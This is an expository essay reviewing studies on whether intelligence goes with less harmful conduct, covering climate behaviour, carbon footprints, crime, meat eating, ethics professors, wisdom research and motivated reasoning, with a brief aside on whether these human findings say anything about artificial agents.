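The British study *Associations Between Big-5 Personality Traits, Cognitive Ability, and Climate Beliefs and Behaviours* (Freminot, Major-Smith and colleagues, 2024) offers more direct evidence about the environment. It used data on people born in and around Bristol in the early 1990s, who took a short IQ test at about 15 and answered questions about the climate at about 30. The researchers allowed for sex, ethnicity and family background, including the mother's education.

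People who had scored higher on IQ tests were more likely to believe that the climate is changing, to worry about it and to blame humans for it. Each extra IQ point multiplied the odds of a firmer belief in climate change by 1.06, which compounds to about 2.4 over 15 points. The same 15 points multiplied the odds of greater concern by about 1.8. These results may not hold everywhere. In the United States, for example, the most numerate people are the most divided over climate change.

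On one question, however, participants with higher scores were more likely to say that their own actions would make no difference to the climate in the long run, and less likely to be unsure. One person's emissions are indeed too small to have a noticeable effect, so a better understanding of a social dilemma can give people a reason to do less.

Higher scorers still reported doing more for the climate. On average, participants said they had taken five of 17 listed actions for the sake of the climate, and those who scored 15 IQ points higher reported about 0.9 more. The link was modest, with IQ accounting for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Of nearly 15,000 children in the original study, only about 2,100 had all the data needed for this result, and those who stayed were more likely to be women and to come from better-off families.

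Counting actions is also a poor way to measure damage. Using less plastic counts as much as flying less, and more than 60 per cent of participants said they had cut down on plastic, while fewer than 20 per cent said they had cut down on flying. Someone who could never afford to fly has no flights to give up, so not flying doesn't add to their count.

### Greener purchases, larger footprints

A person's *carbon footprint* is an estimate of the greenhouse gases their way of life causes, usually measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Good intentions predict it rather badly. *Good Intents, but Low Impacts*, by Moser and Kleinhückelkotten, analysed interviews with 1,012 people in Germany. People who saw themselves as environmentally friendly were the most likely to say they tried to save resources, but income was the best predictor of a person's actual footprint.

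Ghura, Hampton and Whitmarsh (2026), in *Measuring carbon capability beyond the carbon footprint*, found something similar among 2,001 UK residents, whose average footprint was about 10 tonnes a year. The researchers also gave each person a score from −216 to 216 for climate-friendly attitudes, habits, circumstances and civic engagement. Each step up in education added about 9 points to this score, but it also added 0.57 tonnes to the footprint, even among people with the same income.

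Income had a larger effect. Each tenth of the income scale added 0.7 tonnes, or about 6 tonnes from bottom to top. Some of this difference comes from the method, because the researchers based their estimates of shopping emissions partly on what households at each income level typically spend. People who did better on four questions about climate change had smaller footprints, by about 0.3 tonnes per point. This gives the limitation view some support, but the effect is small compared with that of income.

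The researchers' emission factors show how someone can buy greener goods and still pollute more. Suppose a bus driver drives 8,000 miles a year in a medium-sized petrol car, which emits 0.278 kg per mile, and never flies. His travel causes 2.2 tonnes of emissions. A surgeon drives the same distance in an electric car, at 0.076 kg per mile, and causes 0.6 tonnes. But she also flies to Spain and back twice a year. Those flights take about ten hours in total and emit 250 kg per hour, which adds 2.5 tonnes and brings her total to 3.1. She would still count as the more prosocial of the two in the Swedish study, although about six and a half hours of flying are enough to cancel the benefit of her car.

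People like the surgeon do fly more. *Give Up Flights?* cites earlier research in which education predicted past flying better than income did. The wealthiest people in the UK use more energy on flying than the poorest use for everything, according to Carbon Brief's *Richest people in UK 'use more energy flying' than poorest do overall* (2023). *Unlocking global carbon reduction potential by embracing low-carbon lifestyles* estimates that the average carbon footprint worldwide in 2017 was 0.5 tonnes per person in the poorest tenth of households and 15.6 tonnes in the wealthiest tenth.

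None of these footprint studies tested anyone's intelligence, so they don't show whether more intelligent people emit more. More intelligent people tend to get more schooling and earn more, but even if schooling and income are correlated with emissions, intelligence may not be. Suppose intelligence has a correlation of 0.3 with income, and income has a correlation of 0.3 with emissions. If intelligence affected emissions only through income, its correlation with emissions would be 0.09, which is tiny. If it also affected them in other ways, such as by changing what people value, the correlation could be anything from −0.82 to 1.

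The effect of income reflects what people can afford more than how intelligent they are. A bus driver who wins the lottery will probably start flying, though their intelligence hasn't changed. Carbon footprints also leave out much of people's effect on the climate through their work and politics. An engineer who flies often may design wind turbines that save far more emissions than she produces, or she may design oil platforms that add to emissions.

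### Comparing states and nations

Elinder and Erixson cite studies in which countries with higher average IQs had more environmental awareness and less deforestation. In these studies, carbon dioxide emissions rose with average IQ up to a point, then fell at higher levels.

In *Intelligence and Environmental Emissions*, Squalli compared the average IQs and emissions of US states in 2005. He expected states with higher IQs to emit less, because he thought more intelligent people would be more willing to give up something now for a more important benefit later. He found no significant link between IQ and emissions of carbon dioxide or methane, and states with higher IQs emitted more nitrous oxide. He did not think this clearly refuted his hypothesis, and he called for better measures of intelligence.

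Squalli's caution was reasonable. He derived each state's IQ from tests taken by school pupils, but adults do most of the driving and farming. Nitrous oxide comes largely from fertilised soil, so a farming state may emit a lot of it while growing food for people elsewhere. He allowed for some other differences between states, but allowing for all of them is hard with only 50 states.

National IQ figures are worse. The psychologist Richard Lynn and his colleagues compiled the best-known ones, using small or unrepresentative samples for many poor countries. For countries with no test results, they used scores from neighbouring countries. Test scores also rise with schooling and health, so a national average partly measures wealth, which itself affects emissions.

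Comparing national averages could mislead even if the averages were perfectly accurate. A rich country with good schools and many cars could have both higher average scores and higher average emissions than a poor country with few of either, even if people with higher scores emit less within each country. Someone who compared only the averages would conclude that intelligence increases emissions. The Swedish and British studies of individuals are therefore better evidence than any comparison of countries, even though they measure a narrower range of behaviour.

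### Crime, and agents that aren't human

Crime harms others more directly, and here the evidence looks better for the limitation view. Elinder and Erixson cite several studies in which people with lower cognitive ability were more likely to commit crimes. *The IQ Halo effect*, a page on a personal website, generalises from such findings to claim that higher IQ goes with actions, attitudes and beliefs that have morally desirable consequences.

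The crime figures may not show greater concern for others. A man with a good job has more to lose by going to prison, and easier ways to make money than burglary. Clever offenders may also be better at avoiding conviction. And crime includes only the harm that the law forbids. The owner in the example broke no law when he killed all his whales. Most people who eat factory-farmed chicken break no law either, although children with higher IQs are more likely to become vegetarians.

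Crime rates also don't measure the size of each offence. Suppose highly intelligent people are half as likely to commit fraud, but steal four times as much when they do. On average, they would then steal twice as much as other people. These numbers are invented, but the power view could be right about total harm in this way even if intelligent people offend less often.

People who debate the risks of AI disagree about whether these findings about humans apply to machines. Some argue that if intelligence and goals are independent, as the orthogonality thesis suggests, then the lower crime rate among intelligent people needs an explanation. Others reply by analogy that large rockets blow up less often than small experimental ones, but nobody would trust an untested rocket a hundred times larger. The usual answer is that large rockets are safer because engineers test them more, whereas nobody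 tests clever brains more than dull ones, so the human pattern still needs an explanation.

More intelligent people may commit fewer crimes partly because of conditions that humans share whatever their intelligence. Nearly all humans grew up depending on other people, most feel some sympathy, and they live among others who are strong enough to punish them. Under these conditions, someone who plans well will often find that obeying the law is in their interest. An artificial agent might have no sympathy and nobody able to punish it, so the same skill at planning might not lead to the same behaviour. The crime figures can't show how such an agent would behave, because they come entirely from humans.

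The Swedish data have a similar limit. In the draft, the share of men who voted rose by 12.8 percentage points per standard deviation, from about 43 per cent. If it kept rising at that rate, more than 100 per cent of men with an IQ of 168 would vote. The rise must therefore slow at some point, and turnout could then level off or fall. The army's test is little help in finding out which, because it gave everyone with an IQ above 126 the same top score.

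## Do people exploit animals because they have not thought it through?

Giving, voting and crime all concern how people treat one another, but people harm far more animals than humans, and most of those animals are on farms. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, according to figures from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. That is about ten for every person alive, and most are chickens. Nobody counts farmed fish individually, but estimates run to around another hundred billion a year.

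*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) cites an estimate that if everyone in the United States ate 3 per cent less meat, farmers would rear and kill 256 million fewer land animals a year. That implies a total of about 8.5 billion animals a year, or 25 for each resident. Of the animals spared, 98 per cent would have lived in factory farms, which crowd animals together to produce meat cheaply.

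On the limitation view, people farm animals on this scale because they have not thought it through. Few people defend cruelty to animals, so perhaps shoppers don't know how the animals live, or have never considered whether it matters, and would eat differently if they did. If this view is right, people who are more intelligent, who reflect more or who have studied ethics should treat animals better.

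### Clever children and vegetarian adults

More intelligent people are more likely to give up meat. *IQ in childhood and vegetarianism in adulthood* (2007) uses data on 8,170 people in Britain, born in 1970, who took mental tests at age 10 and described their diet at 30. The odds of being vegetarian were 1.38 times as high for each additional standard deviation of childhood IQ. Vegetarians were also more likely to be women, to come from a higher social class and to have better qualifications, though they earned no more. Allowing for sex, class and qualifications reduced the factor to 1.20, which is still unlikely to be due to chance.

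The effect is small in absolute terms, because only 366 people, or 4.5 per cent, called themselves vegetarian. If the odds rise steadily with IQ, about 8 per cent of people with an IQ of 130 would do so, compared with a little over 4 per cent of people with average scores, so most people in both groups would still eat meat.

A third of the self-described vegetarians said they ate fish or chicken. Leaving them out made little difference to the link with IQ, but replacing beef with chicken causes more animal deaths, because a cow yields more than a hundred times as much meat as a chicken. People may also avoid meat for their own health, so a vegetarian diet is imperfect evidence of concern for animals.

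### When the clever animal is a pig

Most people say that an animal's intelligence should affect how we treat it. In *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) tested whether people apply this principle to the animals they eat. The psychologists suspected *motivated reasoning*, in which people reason towards a conclusion that suits them.

Researchers first asked 59 Americans about an invented animal that nobody eats. Participants imagined that scientists on another planet had discovered a species called trablans. Some read that trablans could use tools and solve problems, and others read that trablans could not learn even simple rules. One of the scientists then proposed hunting them, although the expedition had enough food. Of the participants who read about clever trablans, 94 per cent voted to leave them alone, compared with 61 per cent of those who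 read about stupid ones.

In the next experiment, 143 British pork-eaters read about pigs, trablans or tapirs (pig-like animals that people eat in parts of Asia and South America). The text described the animal either as quite clever compared with dogs or as less clever than dogs. Participants then rated how bad and guilty they would feel about eating the animal and about its treatment on farms, and how wrong it was to eat it. The table shows their average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100.

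| Animal | Concern if less clever than dogs | Concern if clever | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 44 | 53 | 9 |
| Tapir | 62 | 78 | 16 |
| Trablan | 54 | 77 | 23 |

Piazza and Loughnan concluded that intelligence made no difference to people's concern for pigs, because the 9-point gap could easily be due to chance. But the three gaps did not differ reliably from one another, so this experiment is weak evidence that people ignore the intelligence of pigs in particular.

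In a third experiment, 117 British participants read either that pigs are cleverer than dogs or the reverse. Some then gave their own opinion, while others predicted the opinion of John, a dog owner whose favourite food is bacon and who had just learned the same thing. Reading that pigs are cleverer raised the concern participants expected from John by 30 points, but raised people's own concern by only 9. This time the difference between the two effects was statistically significant, and it appeared again in a separate sample of 168. Part of the difference may come from how the question was framed, since a story about a bacon lover learning that pigs are clever suggests that he will change his mind.

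People may also avoid such facts. In an unpublished survey of 120 people that Piazza and Loughnan describe, those more committed to eating meat were less interested in reading about the intelligence of pigs (a correlation of −0.28), but no less interested in reading about dogs.

People can also feel better about eating animals by crediting them with less of a mind. Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024), in *Meating of the Minds*, showed 311 American meat-eaters a cow or a pig, once in a field and once on its way to slaughter. Each time, participants rated the animal's capacity for experiences and abilities such as pain, joy and imagination on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.84 for the animal in the field and 4.64 for the animal facing slaughter. In a second experiment, with 232 people, it fell from 4.98 to 4.86. On average, participants still credited the animals facing slaughter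 with minds. The effect seems to be real, but it is too small to explain much of what people eat.

Tan and colleagues also measured working memory, which is closely related to intelligence. People with better working memory rated cows and pigs as having slightly more mind (a correlation of 0.17), which fits the limitation view. But there was no clear sign that reminders of slaughter lowered their ratings any less than other people's.

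### Reasoning harder about humans and dogs

*Speciesism* means giving a being less moral weight because of its species. If speciesism comes from a failure to think, asking people to think should reduce it. Caviola and Capraro (2020) found in *Liking but Devaluing Animals* that the effect of asking people to think depends on which animals they are comparing.

In one of their experiments, the researchers encouraged half of 508 Americans to rely on reason and the other half to rely on emotion, then asked how they would divide $100 between two charities. When the choice was between humans and animals, the reason group gave humans $73 on average, and the emotion group gave them $55. When it was between dogs and pigs, the reason group gave dogs $63, and the emotion group gave them $74. Reasoning therefore made people less generous to animals when the alternative was humans, but fairer to pigs when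 the alternative was dogs. Two other experiments, in which people chose whom to save, produced the same pattern.

This seems to be because people like animals more than they value them. Participants in the charity experiment liked animals about as much as humans, but thought humans should matter much more morally. They liked dogs far more than pigs, but thought the two should matter almost equally. When they relied on emotion, they mostly gave to whichever they liked more, and when they relied on reason, they mostly gave to whichever they thought more important. Reasoning made them apply a ranking they already held. It would presumably make a person who ranked pigs and humans equally more generous to pigs. This is close to Simon's point that reason needs a "should" to start from.

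People told to use reason in these experiments may just give the answer that sounds reasonable. Caviola and Capraro checked this by giving some people no instruction and asking afterwards how they had decided. Those who said they had deliberated prioritized humans over animals more strongly than those who said they had followed their feelings. Even so, thinking for a few minutes during an online survey is a poor substitute for arguing at length with someone who disagrees.

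Children provide another test because they have had less time than adults to think about the matter, and they put humans first less often. *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which most children aged five to nine would save ten dogs rather than one human, while most adults would save one human rather than a hundred dogs.

The researchers wanted to know whether children care less than adults about species or about intelligence. They told 58 American children and 64 adults a story about a magical snowfall that had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less clever, though all could feel pain equally. Participants then saw two sinking boats and could save only one. Children chose the human less often than adults did, even when the person and the monkey were equally clever. Adults also preferred the cleverer of two people and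 the cleverer of two monkeys, but children showed no reliable preference. A similar study of 185 people in Spain also found that children were less inclined to put humans first.

Adults reason better than six-year-olds, but they have also spent longer in a society that eats animals, and the comparison can't separate these influences. It does show that children can care about animals before they reason like adults. Their concern may not protect animals much, though, because most of these children presumably eat the meat their parents serve.

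### What would a person conclude after thinking it through?

Philosophers have thought about animals much harder than most people have, and they still disagree. The best-known argument against speciesism is in Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975). It starts from a principle that most people accept among humans, that equal interests deserve equal consideration. A toothache matters as much in a slow learner as in a genius. Anything that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, and pigs and hens can suffer. So a pig's pain should count as much as an equal pain in a human, unless species itself makes a difference. Singer argues that it doesn't, because species, like race and sex, is only a matter of which group the sufferer belongs to.

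His conclusion does not require giving pigs the vote, which would be no use to them. It also allows that killing a pig may be less bad than killing a person, who usually loses hopes and plans that a pig does not have.

People who give humans priority usually reply that humans differ from other animals in more than species, because humans can reason, plan their lives and hold one another responsible. Kant thought that such capacities gave humans a special status. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard objection that babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities lack some of these capacities, yet almost everyone thinks they matter far more than pigs.

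Philosophers such as Carl Cohen and T. M. Scanlon have answered that these people still belong to a kind whose members typically can reason. Critics find it odd to judge an individual by what others of the same species can do. If only the typical abilities of a species counted, a chimpanzee who learned to talk, plan and keep promises would gain no moral status from those abilities.

Another defence, which *Humans first* connects with the philosopher Bernard Williams, is that humans may favour other humans much as parents favour their own children. This defence covers babies because it doesn't depend on capacities. But members of any other species could make the same argument, so highly intelligent extraterrestrials would be entitled to put one another first at our expense. Racists also appeal to group loyalty, so a defender has to explain why loyalty to a species is better.

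Most people don't seem to rely mainly on the argument from capacities. In six studies with 2,217 participants, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues found that most people put humans first even when the animals had equal or greater mental capacities. Participants gave capacities some weight, but more among animals than among humans. *The moral standing of animals* (2019) found that beliefs about animals' intelligence and feelings do not fully explain why people value some species less, and that more speciesist people tended to be more racist, sexist and homophobic. Some people may therefore favour humans for the same psychological reasons that they favour their own race or sex, but this doesn't settle whether favouring humans is wrong.

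Someone who gives humans priority can still object to factory farming. A chicken raised for meat typically lives for about six weeks, or a thousand hours. If half of those hours are miserable, and an hour of a chicken's misery counts for a hundredth as much as an hour of a human's, the chicken's life contains the equivalent of five hours of human misery, in return for perhaps four dinners. The conclusion depends heavily on how much a chicken's misery counts, which nobody knows how to measure. If it counts for a ten-thousandth as much as a human's, the five hours become three minutes, and if it counts for nothing, there is no misery to weigh against the dinners.

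Philosophers agree more about factory farms than about the status of animals. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, most philosophers who write about the subject think it would be morally better for a typical North American to eat less factory-farmed meat. These philosophers may not be typical, since somebody who sees nothing wrong with eating meat has less reason to write about it.

### What ethics professors eat

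If moral reasoning changes conduct, people who reason about morality for a living should behave differently from others. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) describes a survey of 198 American professors who specialised in ethics, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields. The professors were first asked their opinion of eating mammals, then whether they had done so.

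| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think regularly eating mammals is morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Eat mammals at no meals in a week | 27% | 20% | 14% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors in other fields to condemn eating mammals, but only 8 percentage points less likely to have eaten one at their last evening meal, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect may be larger, judging by the share of each group who never eat mammals, but all these figures are self-reported.

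Much of the connection between professors' opinions about eating meat and their diets comes from those who have stopped eating mammals altogether. In *Young Female Philosophers Must Feel Bad About All That Meat They Eat*, Schwitzgebel (2010) looked at the professors who weren't vegetarians. Those who thought eating meat was somewhat bad seemed just as likely to have eaten it as anyone else.

The pattern extends beyond meat. Schwitzgebel and Rust combined 17 measures of conduct, including voting, replying to students' emails and leaving rubbish at conferences. With each measure weighted equally, ethicists fell short 30 per cent of the time and other philosophers 31 per cent. Ethics books were also more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from university libraries.

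*The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011), an earlier draft of the survey paper, sets out some ways moral reflection might affect people. Reflection might improve both their beliefs and their conduct, or change neither. It might also lead them to adopt beliefs that excuse what they already do, or to reach moral truths that they then fail to act on.

The results on meat fit the last of these best, if eating mammals is wrong. Ethicists who were merely making excuses for eating meat would not condemn it so often. But the survey can't show that studying ethics changed anyone's mind, because people who already worry about animals may be more likely to become ethicists.

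### A class on meat, and the receipts

An experiment can provide better evidence by giving some people a moral argument and others something else. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) ran one with 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, and reported it in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* Singer, who has argued against eating meat for decades, and Cokelet expected the students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel, who had studied the professors, expected no detectable change.

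Some of the students read a ten-page article in which the philosopher James Rachels argued that factory farming causes great suffering and that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify it. They then discussed the article for 50 minutes and could watch an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms. The other students had a similar class on giving to charity. About a week later, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

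The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 per cent of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards the figure fell to 45 per cent in the meat group but stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group, contrary to Schwitzgebel's prediction.

The follow-up, published online in 2021, involved 730 students and gave a similar result. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 per cent at the start of term to 54 per cent after the class. The researchers had receipts for 113 of these students and for 226 others who had not taken the class. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of all purchases among those who took the class, and stayed about the same among the others.

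This time only half of the discussion groups saw the film, and it made no clear difference to opinions. Meat fell to 21 per cent of purchases among students who saw it and to 25 per cent among those who didn't, but there were too few students to tell whether the film caused the extra drop. All the teaching assistants who taught the meat class in the original trial were vegetarians, but most of those in the follow-up weren't, so the effect of the class doesn't seem to depend on having a vegetarian teacher.

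These trials are better evidence for the limitation view than any of the survey results. A short article and an hour of discussion changed what students bought, in a society where almost everyone has already heard of vegetarianism. The assignment of students to classes was not perfectly random, but two trials with similar results are hard to dismiss.

But the change was modest, and came from many students eating slightly less meat. Among the 133 students in the original trial with enough later receipts to judge, only two were clearly vegetarian, and one of them had bought no meat before the class either. Students' opinions also predicted their purchases poorly. The correlation between thinking factory-farmed meat unethical and buying meat was −0.13, so opinion accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in meat buying. In the follow-up, meat made up 20 per cent of purchases by students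 who thought factory-farmed meat unethical and 26 per cent of purchases by the rest.

The effect lasted at least several weeks, but may not last much longer. The follow-up paper describes a trial by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, who taught economics students at Occidental College in Los Angeles about the effects of meat on health and the climate. Meals with meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of the students' lunches and dinners, then gradually returned to roughly their old level by the end of the academic year.

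It is also unclear how much the arguments themselves influenced the students. At the end of the follow-up class, students could anonymously pledge to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 39 per cent did. But the share ranged from 5 per cent in one discussion group to 79 per cent in another, although everybody had read the same article. One teaching assistant said that a student had stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. Social pressure may also help explain the professors' behaviour. Schwitzgebel has suggested that ethicists eat much as their colleagues do, whatever they come to believe, but that a class can change what students think their classmates consider normal.

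### Ignorance, price, habit and indifference

People eat factory-farmed meat partly out of ignorance, since learning about it in class changed some students' opinions and purchases. But 37 per cent of students in the follow-up already thought eating it was unethical before the class, and the researchers estimated that fewer than 5 per cent were vegetarian. So roughly a third of the students seem to have been eating meat while disapproving of how most of it is produced.

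Price can't be the whole explanation either. The campus sold cheese, hummus and peanut butter sandwiches for about $3 to $3.50, while a cheeseburger cost $4.99. In the original trial, the researchers gave students a $10 voucher for a restaurant with well-advertised vegan dishes, so the students weren't spending their own money. About 90 per cent of those who used it still bought meat or fish, and the share was the same whether they had studied meat or charity. Only a third of the vouchers were used, so a small effect of the class could have gone unnoticed.

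Price matters more when a shopper wants chicken and has to choose between a cheap one and one that had a better life. Suppose the cheap chicken costs £4 and the other costs £10. A shopper who would pay £2 extra to spare a bird a miserable life buys the cheap one. After seeing a film about factory farms, she would pay £5 extra. Her concern has more than doubled, but she still buys the cheap chicken because the other costs £6 more. She would switch if the better one came down to £8.

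Her case shows why opinions can change much more than behaviour. New information changes what people buy only if they were already close to switching. Her case also shows why indifference is hard to tell from weak concern. At £10, a shopper who would pay £5 extra and a shopper who would pay nothing extra buy the same chicken. Complete indifference seems to be rare, since most of Piazza and Loughnan's participants wanted to spare even the stupid trablans, but they were giving up only an imaginary meal of an animal they had never tasted. Habit also makes concern hard to measure, because a person who has cooked chicken every Sunday for years may never have considered how much extra she would pay.

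Price also limits what farmers can do. A farmer who gives his chickens more room has higher costs, and if shoppers mostly buy the cheapest bird, he will lose customers to his competitors. He can't afford to change much on his own, even if he knows exactly how his chickens suffer.

Intelligence also affects prices. Breeders, nutritionists and vets have worked out how to raise a chicken to full size in about six weeks and keep thousands alive in one shed. This made chicken cheap enough for people to eat several times a week, so the number of chickens killed has risen enormously. That fits the power view, and it didn't require anyone to care less about chickens. Equally clever food scientists could bring the number down by making a substitute that tastes the same and costs only £1 more than the cheap chicken. The shopper would then buy it even if she had never seen the film.

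## Does wisdom come with intelligence?

The scientists who worked out how to raise a chicken in six weeks were clever, but that doesn't show they were wise. If wisdom comes with intelligence, cleverer people should be better at deciding what is worth doing, and a very intelligent agent should notice when its project is a bad idea. Psychologists have had tests of wisdom since 1990, so there is some evidence on whether the two are linked in humans.

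### How psychologists score a wise answer

Wisdom researchers disagreed for decades about what they were measuring. In 2019 a group of them agreed on a common model, which defines wisdom as morally grounded reasoning about problems that affect other people. Under this model, a wise person considers several viewpoints, knows the limits of their knowledge and balances their own interests against those of others. *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023) describes the model and the main tests of wisdom.

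The psychologist Igor Grossmann developed one of these tests. Participants read a newspaper article about a conflict in society, or a letter to an advice column, and say how they think the conflict will develop and why. Trained raters score each answer on whether it considers six things: the viewpoints of the people involved, the possibility of change, more than one possible outcome, the limits of what the participant knows, a compromise, and a way to end the conflict. The raters judge only the reasoning, because nobody knows how the conflict will turn out.

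*The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership* (Grossmann and Brienza, 2018) discusses a letter from a woman whose husband shows political video clips to their guests. She thinks the guests are too polite to object, and he has refused to stop. A wise answer might admit that she may not know why he does it, note that he could behave differently after the election, and look for an arrangement that suits both him and the guests. A clever but self-centred person might instead collect evidence for her side, such as a list of all the evenings he has spoiled, which could make the marriage worse even if it were accurate.

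In an older test, the Berlin wisdom paradigm, people think aloud about a difficult situation, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. Raters give credit for knowledge about life, attention to the girl's circumstances, tolerance of different values and recognition of uncertainty. Other researchers ask people to rate their own wisdom.

### A weak link with intelligence tests

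Dong and colleagues combined 56 correlations between wisdom and intelligence from 17 samples. The average correlation was small, at 0.12, and varied with the test used.

| Test of wisdom | What it scores | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin wisdom paradigm | Advice on a difficult life problem | 0.22 |
| Bremen wisdom paradigm | Insight into one's own life | 0.08 (not significant) |
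| Grossmann's test | Reasoning about a conflict | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Questionnaires | People's ratings of themselves | 0.03 (not significant) |

If the correlation between intelligence and wisdom is 0.22, the more intelligent of two people picked at random will also score higher for wisdom about 57 times in 100. If the correlation is 0.05, this will happen 51 or 52 times in 100, barely more than the 50 expected by chance.

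The Berlin test probably does better because it counts knowledge as part of wisdom. Across all the tests, wisdom correlated at 0.21 with vocabulary and other measures of what people have learned, but only at 0.07 with measures of how well they solve unfamiliar problems.

Poor measurement may hide part of the link between intelligence and wisdom. Different wisdom tests usually correlate with one another at only 0.2 to 0.4, so they can't all be good measures of the same thing. Grossmann and Brienza also report that a person's wise reasoning varies from day to day at least as much as it varies between people, so a test on a single day is a poor guide to someone's usual wisdom. But this daily variation also counts against the view that wisdom is a by-product of intelligence, because intelligence changes very little from day to day.

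Dong, Weststrate and Fournier write in a plain summary of their research that wisdom seems to need only average intelligence, and that more makes no difference. If so, extra intelligence won't make most people much wiser. But they studied only humans, so their results can't show what happens far above the human range.

They also point out that people who give wise advice may not follow it themselves. The conflicts in these tests are between people, so two skippers who agreed on a wise compromise about who fishes where could get full marks from the raters without considering the fish.

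### Clever people with one-sided judgement

Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, has spent much of his career studying why intelligent people make foolish mistakes. He defines rationality as acting in ways that best achieve one's goals and holding beliefs that fit the evidence. Stanovich and West (2014) argue in *What intelligence tests miss* that IQ tests measure neither of these directly.

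One probabilistic reasoning task involves a virus that infects one person in 1,000. A test always detects the virus, but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of people who don't have it. People are asked how likely it is that someone chosen at random who tests positive has the virus. The most common answer is 95 per cent. But out of 1,000 people, one has the virus and about 50 others test positive by mistake, so the right answer is about 2 per cent. Scores on tasks of probabilistic and scientific reasoning correlate with intelligence at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. More intelligent people tend to do better on these tasks, but many still get them wrong.

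Intelligence seems to help much less with *myside bias*, the tendency to judge evidence in a way that favours what one already believes or the group one belongs to. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), Stanovich, West and Toplak describe an experiment about dangerous cars. One group of Americans read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in another car in a crash, and 78 per cent of them thought the United States should ban it. Another group read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, an American car for which it was true, and only 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it. Participants with above-average intelligence were just as biased as the rest.

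Each participant read only one version, so nothing prompted them to consider what they would think if the countries were reversed. The results differ when researchers tell people to set their opinions aside. In one such task, people must assume that everything people smoke is good for them and that people smoke cigarettes, and then decide whether it follows that cigarettes are good for them. More intelligent people are better at seeing that it does. So intelligence seems to help people ignore their own opinions when asked, but not to make them more likely to do so unasked.

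Most of these studies used university students, whose intelligence varies less than the general population's, so any link is harder to detect. Even so, several of the correlations were zero. The researchers also looked at 15 issues on which people's own circumstances or politics influenced their beliefs. Smokers, for example, were less likely than others to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. The more intelligent half of the participants showed no less bias than the other half on any of the 15 issues.

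Some of the gap in the car experiment may have come from what participants cared about. The German car endangered people in America, while the Explorer endangered people in Germany. Someone who cares more about Americans could give both answers without making any mistake for more intelligence to correct.

Own-side bias matters for harm because the people who judge whether an activity is harmful often profit from it. A skipper may search for faults in a survey that finds few cod, but accept without question one that finds plenty. A similar bias may explain why the British pork-eaters were less moved by the intelligence of pigs than they expected a stranger to be.

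### Does skill with numbers make bias worse?

Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, has defended a more pessimistic view, that reasoning ability can make people more biased. The best-known evidence is about climate change. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, tested the common belief that the public worries too little about the climate because it knows too little science. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, the research group that ran the study, the Americans who knew most about science and reasoned best about technical matters were the most divided by cultural outlook, not the most worried.

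Kahan's explanation is that people use their reasoning to protect their group's beliefs. This can be instrumentally rational, because one person's opinion about the climate has no noticeable effect on it, but an opinion the group rejects may lose that person friends. It is a social dilemma like the one facing the ten skippers, since one person's mistaken belief does little harm but the same mistake made by many people can harm everyone.

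A survey can't show how people reason, so Kahan and other colleagues ran an experiment, which they reported in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). Participants saw invented results and had to say whether gun control had reduced or increased crime.

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

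In one version of the data shown to participants, crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with gun control and 84 per cent of those without, so the figures favour gun control. But *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* explains that people often compare the number of cities where crime rose, 223 with gun control and 107 without, and conclude that gun control increases crime. Other participants saw the results reversed, and some saw the same numbers presented as results for a skin-rash treatment.

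More numerate people did much better on the skin treatment question. On the gun control question, their answers depended on their politics, and the gap between the two sides was widest among the most numerate. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that people use their skill selectively. For example, a numerate opponent of gun control may see that 223 is more than 107, like the conclusion and stop there. An equally numerate supporter dislikes that conclusion, so she works out the percentages and finds the right answer. People who are bad with numbers mostly miss the right answer whichever side they are on.

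### Other researchers try again

This result became famous, but it has not replicated well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list ten earlier attempts by other researchers. One, in Australia, reproduced the effect, six did not, and three had mixed results. Even this count is disputable. One of the three, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), appears among the failures in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*

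*Failure of failure to replicate* (2018) reproduces emails in which Kahan objected to one early failed replication. He wrote that its sample differed from his in size and in how much participants varied in numeracy and politics. The objection was reasonable, because a small group of people with similar numeracy and politics might not show the effect even if it is real.

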